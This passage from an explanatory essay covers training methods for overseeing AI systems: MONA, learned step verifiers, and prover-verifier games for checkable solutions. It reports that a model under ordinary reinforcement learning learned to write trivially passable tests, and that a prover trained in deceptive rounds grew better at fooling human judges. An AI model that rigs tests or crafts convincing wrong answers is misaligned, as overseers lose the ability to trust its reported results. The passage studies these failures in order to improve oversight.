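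In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a version of the idea into a training method and tested it. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, whereas MONA rewards it for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how useful it will be later. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, and its measured reward rose while its programs remained poor. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were much better.

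The overseer's estimate must not depend on what happened afterwards, or the incentive to rig the tests returns. Farquhar and colleagues say that this rules out several automatic ways of producing step labels, including the one in the Math-Shepherd paper. A grader trained on continuations therefore lacks the safety benefit that people often expect from process supervision, even though it grades every step.

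Training an agent with MONA prevents it from learning harmful strategies that nobody understands, but Farquhar and colleagues agree with Byrnes that it also rules out excellent ones. They don't recommend the method for today's systems, because the harm those systems could do is still limited.

An example from chess supports Byrnes's claim about the size of the loss. Regan could not explain the quiet king move that forces mate in 99, so he would have had no grounds to approve it. The move can be checked by judging each possible reply, but there are far too many replies for a person to judge. No fast grader is likely to get every move right either, because a grader that did would solve the game.

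The mathematics results are more favorable to Stuhlmüller and Byun, because step labels did as well as outcome labels or better. However, the labelers could follow all the steps, so the results don't show whether step labels would reject good steps that labelers can't follow. The chess study by Kim and colleagues doesn't show this either. Their models kept their accuracy because a network that had learned from Stockfish gave them a second reward for good moves, whether or not anyone could explain those moves. The result might be very different if that reward were removed and a club player approved the moves.

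Whether step-by-step grading is worth the loss in performance depends largely on how far the outcome can be trusted. As Farquhar and colleagues note, move 37 was safe to reward because the rules of Go define winning exactly. A chess developer likewise has no reason to give up strong moves for the sake of an explanation. But someone training a system to plan vaccine policy can't wait 30 years for the result, and the system can learn to game a proxy that arrives sooner. In that case, an approved plan that is good but not optimal may be the best available.

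### Training graders and solvers for checkability

Human approval doesn't scale to millions of solutions, so in practice a learned grader has to stand in for the person. Maria-Florina Balcan, Avrim Blum, Zhiyuan Li and Dravyansh Sharma worked out in 2025 how many examples it takes to learn a verifier for step-by-step reasoning. In the simplest setting, the learner sees solutions with correct labels and chooses from a finite set H of possible verifiers, one of which is always right. To make errors on at most a fraction ε of solutions, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see

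(1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

examples and choose any verifier that fits them all. If 100 bits are enough to describe each verifier, and ε and δ are both 1%, this comes to about 7,400 examples.

That is encouragingly few, but the guarantee covers only solutions from the same source as the examples, and a model that trains against the verifier soon produces different ones. Balcan and colleagues therefore also consider a stronger goal, which is to reject *every* faulty solution to most problems, whoever wrote it. A verifier can learn to do this from a similar number of problems if each has only a few acceptable solutions and the learner sees all of them. If each has many and the learner sees just one, learning requires further assumptions about the set of verifiers.

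The theory also assumes that the set contains a correct verifier, which is reasonable for derivations. But grading a step of a search can be NP-complete, and in that case no number of examples will produce a fast verifier that is always right, unless P = NP.

Besides improving the grader, researchers can train the solver to write solutions that are easier to grade. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 on grade-school math. They found that a model trained only to get the right answer wrote solutions that were harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging less optimized ones.

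Their remedy was a game between a large prover and a small verifier. The prover was rewarded in helpful rounds for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in deceptive rounds for wrong solutions that did. The verifier then trained on both kinds, and the game repeated. The verifier became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solutions more accurately. But the training also made the prover better at deceiving people, who became worse at spotting errors in the deceptive solutions.

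Here too, training for checkability reduced the gain in accuracy, with the helpful prover improving only about half as much as a model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax*. A later proposal, the decoupled prover-verifier game, is meant to avoid it by using two models. One is trained only to solve problems, and the other learns to rewrite the solutions so that a weak verifier can check them, without changing the answer.

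This may work well for mathematics, where the solver's draft usually contains the argument in some form. The chess network's draft is a list of percentages, so the second model would have to find the argument itself.
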